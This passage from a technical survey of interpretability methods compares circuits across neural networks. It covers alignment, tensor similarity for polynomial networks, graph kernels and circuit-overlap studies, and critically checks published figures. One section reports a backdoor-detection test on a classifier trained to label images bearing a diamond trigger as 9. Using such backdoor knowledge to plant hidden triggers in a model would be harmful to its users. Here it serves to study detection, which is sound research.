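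In trained networks, too, good matches with a third network do not guarantee a good match between the other two. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) aligned pairs of image classifiers both directly and through a third network. The indirect route also reduced the barrier between wide networks, but it paired the neurons quite differently. The neuron identified as the counterpart of one in a circuit may therefore depend on the route.

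A low barrier does not guarantee that the networks' parts correspond. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide image classifiers without aligning them. For VGG-11 networks 16 times the usual width, this reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 points when the networks were first aligned by weight matching. The averaged networks also stayed accurate when the researchers shuffled the neurons at random. At this width, each network's weights barely respond to the other's activations, so the averaged network behaves like the two networks running side by side with their outputs added together.

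The barrier also depends on the whole model, so two networks that share a circuit can have a high barrier between them because they differ elsewhere. Blending only the circuit's weights would not isolate the circuit, because its performance would still depend on the rest of whichever network it was placed in.

### Scoring only a circuit's heads

The head-matching cost is easier to restrict to a circuit. If the circuit has k heads in each network, we can compute a k × k table of costs, find the pairing with the lowest total and take the square root of that total. This calculation needs no data and ignores everything outside the circuit. Theus and colleagues used the cost only to pair heads before blending, so their experiments do not show how well it would separate matching circuits from unrelated ones. Tran and colleagues provide some evidence that a similar cost produces sensible pairings.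 In tests with four heads, they ranked all 24 possible orders by the barrier each produced, and the order chosen by their cost ranked between second and fifth on average.

The rotation should be fitted to all the weights of the two networks, including those for individual tokens. Suppose that a circuit in one network has a single head, which reads the direction for plural nouns and writes it back to the residual stream, and a head in another network does the same for past-tense verbs. A rotation fitted to these heads alone can turn one direction into the other and give a distance of 0. Fitting it to all the weights makes this much less likely. With this method, though, aligning network A with C directly may give a different rotation from aligning A with B and then B with C, so the triangle inequality can fail.

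Even a moderate error in the rotation changes the measured distance considerably. Suppose two identical heads read and write a single direction of length 1, so that each OV matrix is uuᵀ, and their QK matrices match perfectly. If the alignment leaves the two directions an angle θ apart, the distance is √2·sin θ instead of 0. An error of 10 degrees gives 0.25 and an error of 45 degrees gives 1, while heads that use perpendicular directions are only 1.41 apart. Theus and colleagues found that the rotations from weight matching and learned matching differed mostly by angles of up to 45 degrees. They considered these differences minor, but an error near 45 degrees could make two identical heads look almost unrelated.

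Using the cost as a score requires two further corrections. Li and Shen point out that with RMSNorm, we can multiply everything written to the residual stream by the same positive number without changing the model's output. This rescales the OV matrices, so we would have to bring them to a common scale before comparing them. In models with RoPE, we would also have to compare the position-dependent matrices W_Qᵀ R W_K.

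The weights of two trained networks may also remain far apart after a good alignment. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) reports that weight matching reduces this distance less than researchers had assumed. Matching mainly aligns the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly, which can be enough to lower the loss barrier between the networks. Two attention heads could therefore do similar work even if their weights still differ greatly after matching.

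If we fit the rotation and the pairing to the circuit itself, an imperfect search can only overestimate the smallest possible distance. A small measured distance therefore means that a close match exists, but a large one could mean either that the circuits differ or that the search failed. Tran and colleagues note that we generally can't prove an alignment is the best one.

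## Exact comparison in networks built from polynomials

If we could write out each network's function as a list of coefficients, we could compare the lists without searching for an alignment. Polynomials allow this, because two polynomials give the same output for every input only if their coefficients agree. ReLU, GELU and softmax are not polynomials, so an ordinary transformer has no such list. Tensor similarity, the score that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed, therefore applies only to networks that don't use these functions.

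### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer gets its nonlinearity from multiplication. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, u and v, and multiplies the two sums they produce:

(u·x)(v·x).

The layer's outputs are weighted sums of these products. The layer is the gated feed-forward layer described earlier, without its activation function σ. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that a third-order tensor (a three-dimensional array of numbers) can describe such a layer completely. This made it possible to extend Elhage and colleagues' account of transformer circuits beyond attention to feed-forward layers.

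To find the tensor, we multiply out the neurons. In (u·x)(v·x), the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is uᵢvⱼ, so one neuron has the coefficient matrix uvᵀ. If neuron h has outgoing weight wₖₕ to output k, that output equals xᵀAₖx, where

Aₖ = Σₕ wₖₕ uₕvₕᵀ.

The tensor A is the stack of these matrices, one for each output. To include linear and constant terms, we add an extra input that always equals 1.

Reordering the neurons changes only the order of the terms in the sum. If we double u and halve v, the product stays the same, and if we split a neuron into several copies, their contributions add up to the original one. None of these changes affects the tensor, so we can compare two layers without searching over them. The tensor's size depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, so the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

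### The cosine between two tensors

One redundancy remains. A neuron with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x1·x2. If we exchange u and v, it computes x2·x1, which is the same function, but the coefficient matrices are different:

( 0 1 )  and  ( 0 0 )
( 0 0 )     ( 1 0 )

Tensor similarity is the cosine

⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. For these two matrices it is 0, because they have no nonzero entry in common.

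Symmetrisation solves this by replacing each matrix with the average of itself and its transpose. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, explain, the part that this removes contributes zero to the output for every input. Both matrices become

( 0 ½ )
( ½ 0 )

and the cosine is 1.

The score is also 1 for a network that reaches the same function with two neurons,

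x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4.

The first neuron's coefficient matrix consists of four 1s. The second has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives the symmetrised matrix above.

After symmetrisation, the diagonal holds the coefficients of the squares, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of a product such as x1·x2. Every quadratic function therefore has exactly one symmetric matrix. A cosine of 1 means one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, so for a single layer the score is 1 exactly when the functions are equal up to a positive factor.

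### Gaussian inputs

The score is closely related to a comparison of outputs. Suppose we give two networks inputs whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, and average the product of their outputs. For bilinear layers with one output and no constant input, the average is

2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)·tr(B),

where A and B are the symmetrised matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for polynomials of any degree. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each network on its own gives a Gaussian version of the score.

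The two versions agree for x1·x2, because its trace is 0, but they disagree for x1² and x2². These functions share no nonzero coefficients, so their tensor similarity is 0, while the Gaussian version is 1/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.33. In a post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present tensor similarity as equal to output similarity on Gaussian inputs, though a footnote calls this "a very tight approximation". The example of x1² and x2² shows that the gap can be large for simple functions.

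### Computing the score layer by layer

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a network with L layers has degree up to 2ᴸ (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*). With three layers and a 32 × 32 greyscale image, the full tensor would have 1,025⁸ entries for each output, or about 10²⁴.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building it. For each layer, they compute a table G that holds the inner product between every function in that layer of one network and every function in the same layer of the other. The table for the inputs is the identity matrix, because both networks receive the same inputs. Now take a neuron with incoming weights u and v in the first network, and one with incoming weights s and t in the second. Their inner product is

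½[(uᵀGs)(vᵀGt) + (uᵀGt)(vᵀGs)].

The two terms cover the two ways of pairing the incoming weights, which accounts for symmetrisation. Combining these numbers with the outgoing weights gives the table for the next layer. At the last layer, the diagonal entries pair each output with its counterpart, and their sum is the inner product of the two networks. The calculation needs a few matrix multiplications per layer. Because the table includes every pair of hidden neurons, they don't need to be matched beforehand.

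This shortcut weakens the guarantee because it symmetrises each layer separately, whereas a full symmetrisation would average over every order of all the inputs to the polynomial. For example, two networks with two layers and an extra input equal to 1 can compute x1·x2 in different ways. One multiplies x1 by x2 in its first layer, then multiplies the result by 1 in its second. The other multiplies x1 and x2 each by 1 in its first layer, then multiplies the results together in its second. Their score is 0 because every entry in the first layer's table is 0, including the inner product of x1·x2 with x1·1.

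The score can also be 0 without a constant input, as when one network squares x1 and x2 and multiplies the squares, while the other multiplies x1 by x2 and squares the product. Both compute the same function. For deeper networks, a score of 1 still guarantees that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but networks with equal functions can score below 1. The earlier statement that the score is 1 "exactly when" the functions match holds in full only for a single layer.

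Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the full symmetrisation because it would take too much computation. The score therefore depends on which layer contains a mechanism, which they had wanted to avoid. The Gaussian version depends only on outputs, so it would give 1 in both examples, but their general formula for it assumes a fully symmetrised tensor.

### Components inside a larger network

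We can compare whole networks without aligning them because their inputs and outputs have fixed coordinates. The first pixel is the same input in both networks, and the digit 9 has the same output. Two language models need a shared vocabulary for their coordinates to match in this way. Rotations of the spaces between input and output cancel when we multiply the layers together.

A component inside a network reads from a space that has no fixed coordinates. Suppose a neuron computes x1·x2 from the residual stream, and in a copy of the network the whole stream is rotated counterclockwise by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are y1 = (x1 − x2)/√2 and y2 = (x1 + x2)/√2. In the copy, the neuron has to compute (y2² − y1²)/2, which equals x1·x2. The symmetrised matrices of the two neurons are

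( 0 ½ )  and  ( −½ 0 )
( ½ 0 )     (  0 ½ )

The score is 0 even though the neurons do the same job and the two networks compute the same function. Rotating the space that a component writes to causes the same problem.

Both matrices have eigenvalues ½ and −½, so comparing eigenvalues would ignore the rotation. But it would also ignore which directions the neurons read, so it would match a neuron that combines two grammatical features with one that combines two colours.

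For a component in the first layer, we can instead include the embedding matrix E, which turns the raw input into a stream vector. The coefficients on the raw input are then EᵀAE. A rotation Q changes E to QE and A to QAQ⁻¹, and the result stays the same:

(QE)ᵀ(QAQ⁻¹)(QE) = EᵀAE.

To compare components in later layers, we would have to either include everything before them, so the score would no longer describe those components alone, or align the two streams, with all the difficulties of the search. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare whole networks and single outputs in their experiments, and they name comparing individual paths through a deep transformer as a natural next step.

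### Forgetting, grokking and a small language model

In the main experiments, they compared checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in its training. They scored every pair of checkpoints and looked for blocks, which are stretches of training in which the checkpoints resemble one another.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a network with a single bilinear layer on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house-number digits. They started with the digits 0 to 4, then added the remaining digits one at a time. After adding 9, they continued training on the same data as a control, then removed 9 and finally restored it. Networks often lose an ability once the training data no longer requires it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

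Tensor similarity grouped the checkpoints without 9 together, so the network after the removal resembled the one from before it had learned the digit. CKA on the outputs and the cosine between the raw weights showed this much less clearly. Since the tensor has a separate matrix for each output, the researchers could also compare the digits individually. The matrix for 9 split the checkpoints exactly by whether 9 was in the training data, and grouped the control stage with the checkpoints that had just learned 9.

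The second experiment concerned grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns to solve new ones. A network with one bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. The scores formed three blocks, for the random starting network, the memorising network and the final solution. They also kept changing as the network adjusted the frequencies it used to represent the numbers.

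The language experiment used a transformer with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters. Each head multiplies two query-key scores together instead of using softmax, which keeps the attention polynomial. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several blocks of checkpoints with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

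This result is harder to interpret. The model kept learning common word sequences for most of training, so some real change occurred, but the researchers did not investigate what the transitions correspond to. This was also their only main experiment with more than one nonlinear layer, so part of the change in the score could come from computations moving between layers.

A reader of the post objected that, for language models, a large share of the difference might come from behaviour on random strings that never occur in practice. One of the researchers replied that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that the formula can also weight inputs according to a dataset. This weighting would make the score more relevant to ordinary text, but would also make it depend on data, which the method was meant to avoid.

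### The backdoor test

The backdoor test used the network described at the start, which learned to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of pictures with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test pictures stayed at 81%. The gap for each measure is the average similarity among checkpoints from the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between checkpoints from before and after it. A larger gap means the measure separates the two sides more clearly.

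| Measure | Gap between before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure is the clearest, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needs no pictures. The figure of 0.43 requires knowing which digit the attacker chose, and the researchers concede that this would be cheating. They add that tracing the change to individual outputs would mostly have pointed to 9 anyway, though the change also affected the output for 4.

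The test shows that the weights contain evidence of a change that clean pictures barely reveal. It doesn't show that the change can be recognised as a backdoor, because harmless further training also alters a network's function. To detect backdoors with the score, we would need to know how large the gap usually is after fine-tuning on clean data. The measures also have different scales, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.24 is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers say that the score can locate a difference but can't identify what it is.

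### Separately trained networks

The paper's main experiments compare checkpoints from a single run, so they do not test the property that matters most for comparing circuits across models. Two additional experiments involve separate training runs.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a second SVHN network from a different random start, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. They subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one to isolate the change from learning 9, then compared this difference with the checkpoints of the original network. The similarity fell when they removed 9 from the original network's training and recovered when they restored it. The subtraction and the comparison need no alignment because all the tensors use the same pixels and digits as coordinates.

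In the other experiment, small networks had to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. The researchers trained five networks on each of nine kinds of input and saved each network at 14 points during training. They checked whether pairs of saved networks with similar tensors also had similar outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight kinds of input and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. The last position is almost never correct for those inputs, so many of the weights have no effect on the answers but still affect the tensor similarity.

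Many of these networks had not solved the task. A bilinear layer without a constant input gives the same output for x and −x, which limited accuracy to about 50% or less on the six kinds of input that are symmetric around zero. The experiment supports using the score as an estimate of output similarity, but it provides little evidence about whether trained networks share mechanisms.

Pearce and colleagues come closer to comparing parts of separately trained networks. They break the symmetrised matrix for each output into eigenvectors eᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, so that

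xᵀAₖx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector acts as an input pattern that the layer detects. In networks with one bilinear layer that classify handwritten digits, the leading patterns often resemble a stroke of the digit or the whole digit. Across five training runs, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with higher values for larger networks. This is good evidence that the runs produced similar patterns. However, the eigenvectors may not match the features a network uses, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another and features need not be.

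Some theorems go further and show when equal functions imply equal weights, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) cites one for networks whose neurons raise the weighted sum of their inputs to a fixed power. The paper uses it with powers of at least 6m² − 6m, where m is twice the width of the widest hidden layer, and the result then holds for almost all weights. Even a network with hidden layers of four neurons would need a power of at least 336.

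Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* that under mild conditions the function also determines the weights, up to such symmetries, for almost all networks whose layers never widen from input to output. This result doesn't cover Pearce and colleagues' language models, whose feed-forward layers widen from 512 to 2,048 dimensions. And we have already seen two different sets of neurons that compute the quadratic function x1·x2.

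### How well polynomial networks perform

Tensor similarity doesn't apply to most leading models, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call its main limitation. They argue that polynomial networks perform competitively, and that these networks would be useful for testing interpretability methods even if they didn't. The evidence for competitive performance is fairly good, but most of it comes from networks that are only partly polynomial.

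Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models, in language models with about 30 million parameters. The SwiGLU models reached the bilinear models' final loss with 6% less data, but the two performed almost equally well when given equal training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers by gradually removing the activation function during further training, which raised the loss by about 0.05. All these models kept softmax attention, so their overall functions were not polynomials.

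Riggs replaced the attention as well, in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026). With about 500 million parameters, the polynomial variant needed about 4% more data than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the variant is between 15% worse and 10% better overall. The new attention increased the parameter count by about 10%. Smaller models of this kind did much worse, possibly because Riggs used settings tuned for softmax attention. The models also normalised their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation.

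For images, *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) presented networks that matched or outperformed ordinary ones without using activation functions. On ImageNet, its convolutional network with 26 million parameters reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for a similar ordinary network, but used about 23% more computation. The network relies on LayerNorm, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so it does not compute a polynomial either. Dooms and colleagues tested networks that become purely polynomial after training, apart from a final softmax. On SVHN, these were between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

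So the restriction may only slightly reduce the performance of new models, at least at moderate sizes, but it remains a serious obstacle to comparing circuits in existing models such as Llama or Qwen. Converting them first, as with TinyLlama, involves further training that may change the circuits.

### Approximating ordinary networks

Another option is to leave the networks unchanged and compare polynomial approximations of them. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that best approximates a feed-forward layer, ordinary or gated, on Gaussian inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits, quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. The formulas required too much computation for the more realistic input distribution in that test, so Belrose and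 Rigg had to refine the quadratic approximation by training it.

The approximation makes the comparison depend on the assumed inputs again. For a single ReLU with standard normal inputs, the best quadratic is about 0.2x² + 0.5x + 0.2, which explains about 97% of the variance. At x = −10, however, the quadratic gives about 15, while ReLU gives 0. Two networks could therefore have nearly identical approximations but behave very differently on unusual inputs, including those that trigger a backdoor. In a deep network, errors from one layer would also change the inputs to the next.

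Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, also work with ordinary networks, including ones of different widths and depths. They train an auxiliary network to predict activation measures such as CKA from the weights that produce the activations. Its output does not depend on the order of neurons and heads or on the choice of coordinates inside a head. Once trained, it can compare new models without running them on data. But it only estimates the similarity, and its training targets come from activations on a fixed set of inputs, so even a perfect prediction would have the weaknesses of the activation measures.

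## Comparing extracted circuits as graphs

As the relu(relu(x)) example showed, two networks can have identical activations but different connections. In circuit discovery, researchers find the connections by changing what one component sends to another and measuring the effect on the output. The result is a graph, and we can compare two graphs without comparing the weights or activations behind them.

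### From a network to a graph

The search starts from a graph of the whole model. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 such edges in Pythia-1.4B, a fairly small language model.

Most of these edges hardly matter for any given task. To find the ones that do, researchers use pairs of prompts. For example, the original prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", and a corrupted version changes the names so that the answer is different. In activation patching, researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace what one node sends to another with the value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary"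 drops sharply, the edge matters, and the size of the drop is its score. Faster methods, such as EAP-IG, use gradients to estimate all the edges' scores at once.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe how the scores usually become a circuit. Researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts, rank the edges, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. They measure this with the faithfulness score

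(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the preference for the correct answer over the corrupted one, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If these preferences are 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with everything patched, the faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The graph therefore depends on the prompts, the corruption, the scoring method and the cut-off, as well as on the model.

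### Edge overlap and edit distance

The simplest way to compare two circuits is by the Jaccard index of their edge sets A and B, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50 of them, their Jaccard index is 50/150 ≈ 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges also appear in the other.

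Graph edit distance is the smallest number of additions and deletions that turns one graph into the other. If the nodes have fixed names and we count only edges, it is 100 in this example, since we delete 50 edges and add 50. Large circuits have more edges to change, so we normalise the distance by dividing it by the size of the graphs. Dividing by |A ∪ B| gives 1 − J, which is a metric. Dividing by |A| + |B| instead breaks the triangle inequality. For example, if one circuit has only edge a, another has only edge b, and a third has both, then the first two are 1 apart but each is only 1/3 away from the third.

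Both measures require us to know which nodes correspond. Within one model, layer and head numbers identify them, but between models these numbers are arbitrary. Suppose a model has a single layer with two heads, and its circuit for some task runs from the input through head 1 to the output. In a copy of the model with the heads reordered, the circuit runs through head 2. The two models compute the same function, but their circuits have no edges in common, so the Jaccard index is 0 and the edit distance is 4.

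If we try both ways of pairing the heads and keep the better one, the index rises to 1. This is the orbit construction again. Relabelling both graphs in the same way doesn't change 1 − J, so its smallest value over all relabellings is still a metric. However, finding the best relabelling is NP-hard in general.

Free relabelling is also too lenient, because every circuit that runs from the input through a single head to the output has the same shape. A circuit whose head copies names would match one whose head tracks whether a noun is plural. To prevent this, the nodes need labels that describe what they do without depending on their numbering, such as the type of component or the size of its effect on the answer.

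### Graph kernels

A graph kernel avoids the search for a matching. It typically counts small patterns in each graph and compares the counts. Suppose we count edges and two-step paths. The chain a → b → c has two edges and one two-step path, so its counts are (2, 1). The fork with edges a → b and a → c has counts (2, 0). The kernel K is the dot product of the counts, and we normalise it by

K(G₁, G₂) / √(K(G₁, G₁) · K(G₂, G₂)).

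For the chain and the fork, this is 4/√(5 · 4) ≈ 0.89. The calculation doesn't use the nodes' names, so reordering heads or neurons doesn't change the result.

Like CKA, the normalised kernel is a cosine, so its arccosine obeys the triangle inequality. But different graphs can have an angle of zero between them, so a score of 1 doesn't prove that two graphs are the same. For example, two separate copies of the chain have counts (4, 2), which are proportional to the single chain's (2, 1), so comparing them with the single chain gives a score of 1. That may suit a comparison meant to ignore duplicated components.

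### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee and colleagues use graph kernels in the Circuit Alignment Score. Their main tests use PACS, which contains images of seven classes, such as dogs and guitars, in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They freeze an image classifier's weights and insert small trainable networks, called adapters, at three points, usually in the later layers. After training the adapters and a new output layer, they extract one circuit for each class in each domain.

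The nodes are adapter neurons and, in Vision Transformers, also attention heads. The researchers set each neuron to zero, measure how much the score for the correct class changes, and keep the 30 neurons with the largest effects at each adapter. They find the edges by setting a selected neuron to zero and measuring the change in the selected neurons at the next adapter. Their default kernel counts small tree-shaped patterns. Their other kernels count walks along the edges or match the nodes by optimal transport, which soft matching also uses.

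Comparing every class in one domain with every class in another gives a table of kernel similarities. As before, the score is the mean of the diagonal entries minus the mean of the others. In the earlier example with two classes, same-class similarities of 0.9 and different-class similarities of 0.1 give a score of 0.8. If the two classes swap circuits in one domain, the score falls to −0.8. The score cannot simply be converted into a distance, because a domain compared with itself does not always score 1. If the circuits for different classes in a domain have a similarity of 0.4, that domain's score with itself is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

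Banerjee and colleagues tested how well the score predicts accuracy in an unfamiliar domain. They trained 48 models, covering four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. They trained each model on three domains and averaged its score over the pairs of those domains. They then ranked the models by this average and compared that ranking with the models' ranking by accuracy on the fourth domain. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

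| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The score also ordered the domains sensibly. It was 0.62 between paintings and photographs but 0.28 between photographs and sketches, whereas CKA rated photographs and sketches as the more similar pair.

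The comparison with CKA is hard to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of how CKA was calculated. In the main text, the researchers apply it to numerical summaries of the circuit graphs, but in an appendix they apply it to the activations of the last hidden layer. The source of the accuracies they predict is also unclear. The main text describes testing the trained models on the fourth domain, but a footnote attributes the accuracies to the repository of DomainBed, a public benchmark.

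The results also depend on the settings. The reported results use the number of neurons that gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the unfamiliar domains, which someone without data from those domains could not know. On PACS, keeping 5 neurons per layer instead of 30 lowers the correlation to 0.71, slightly below the correlation for ordinary accuracy on held-out images. Banerjee and colleagues also justify their choice by the point at which adding neurons stops improving the circuit's own accuracy, and most of the settings they tried gave correlations of about 0.8 or more.

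Extracting the circuits requires labelled images from the training domains, newly trained adapters, and thousands of runs, each with one neuron switched off (6,144 for each class in ResNet-50), although the researchers describe the method as working from a model's weights alone. The circuits also consist largely of neurons that the researchers added. Narrower adapters give higher scores, apparently because they have less capacity to represent differences between domains. The average score on PACS was 0.48 with the narrowest adapters and 0.31 with the widest.

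The main limitation for comparing circuits across models is that each score compares circuits within one model. The closest the researchers come to comparing different models is an experiment with generated images that change gradually from paintings to photographs. They trained models on each stage from identical starting weights, and the score fell steadily as the images changed. The kernel allows comparisons between unrelated models, but the high correlation is not evidence that they would work.

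Even within one model, the kernels may miss some rerouting. Banerjee and colleagues give the kernels each node's importance and each edge's weight, but apparently not the indices that identify the neurons. If so, a circuit that moved to entirely different neurons but kept its shape and weights would get a perfect similarity score with the original, even though their first requirement is sensitivity to rerouting.

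### Arithmetic circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports that circuits for adding numbers modulo 113 have 52 to 82% structural similarity across the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

One method represents circuits as graphs whose nodes are features, extracted from each model's layers with auxiliary networks similar to sparse autoencoders. An edge's weight is the sensitivity of a later feature to an earlier one, multiplied by the earlier feature's activation. To compare two models, the method matches features whose activations correlate and computes the Jaccard index of the matched edges.

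| Models | Modular addition | Factual recall | Resolving pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The arithmetic figures therefore start at 0.68, not 0.52, and go up to 0.82. The highest is for two sizes of Llama, and the figures for models from different families range only from 0.68 to 0.73.

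The figure of 0.82 also conflicts with the reported sizes of the circuits. The arithmetic circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. If each edge has at most one counterpart, the circuits can share at most 3,412 edges, and the index cannot exceed 3,412/8,923 ≈ 0.38. The factual recall circuits have 4,891 and 9,234 edges, which limits their index to 0.53, but the reported figure is 0.74. Either the matching lets several edges count as one, or the index values come from different circuits than the reported sizes do.

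The circuits also leave out attention heads, and the features fail to capture 15 to 20% of the variance in the layers' activations. Uddin and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't report how much overlap their matching would produce between unrelated circuits. The percentages in the table are therefore not reliable estimates of how much of a circuit two models share, but their ordering is plausible, with arithmetic circuits more alike than circuits for language tasks, and models from one family more alike than models from different families.

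### Different graphs from the same model

Even within a single model, a new extraction can give a rather different graph. Makou and colleagues changed the prompts while keeping the task fixed, and Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across tasks and discovery methods. The table lists the overlaps these studies found, each between two circuits from the same model.

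| Difference between the two extractions | Jaccard index | Study |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of similar prompts | 0.39 to 0.80 (edges) | Makou and colleagues |
| Rarer or more common words | 0.37 to 0.76 (edges) | Makou and colleagues |
| Variant of the same task | medians of 0.45 to 0.55 (edges) | Rai and colleagues |
| Discovery method | 0.28 to 0.60 (edges) | Makou and colleagues |
| Discovery method | 0.23 (heads and layers) | Li and Subramani |
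| Task | 0.56 (heads and layers) | Li and Subramani |

In the last two rows, two methods produced less similar circuits on the same task than one method did on two different tasks.

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits across five Pythia models for a copying task. The model reads five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The task is the same whether the words are rare or common. The circuits for rare words differed from those for common words, but only slightly more than circuits from repeated extractions with words of similar frequency differed from each other.

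They then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do. They took the edges found under every condition and added those found only for one range of word frequencies. On average, the added edges improved results on the other conditions by 81 to 97% as much as in their own range, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly in their own range. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialization. The same pipeline found a functional difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so it can detect real specialisation. In the Pythia models, it could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

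The result depends on testing exactly the edges the method selected. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any selected component, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. For the edges common to all conditions, keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Rai and colleagues found that differences between circuits often matter. They varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants on three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median edge overlap was 0.54 when both circuits worked on the other variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Edge overlap therefore hardly predicts whether two circuits are interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, Makou and colleagues found that circuits with an overlap of only 0.37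 appeared to do the same computation.

A circuit can also combine several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, circuit discovery returned a single circuit that was faithful to both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the circuits found for the tasks separately, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. If a single task involves several mechanisms, the graph will depend on how often the prompts trigger each one.

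### Heads, neurons and features

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent (the same units recur across prompts) and specific (removing a circuit harms its own task more than other tasks). They used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

When the nodes were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the circuits were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to that task. With EAP-IG, the units that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89% of the circuit for a single prompt, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the nodes were individual neurons, the recurring units made up only 4% of a typical circuit, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's.

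The large overlap between tasks comes mainly from feed-forward layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer without using the same neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

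Graphs of heads and layers from two models may look similar because most tasks use the same general components. Graphs of neurons may look different even when the models solve the task in the same way, because the neurons in each model's graph change from prompt to prompt.

### Soft circuits

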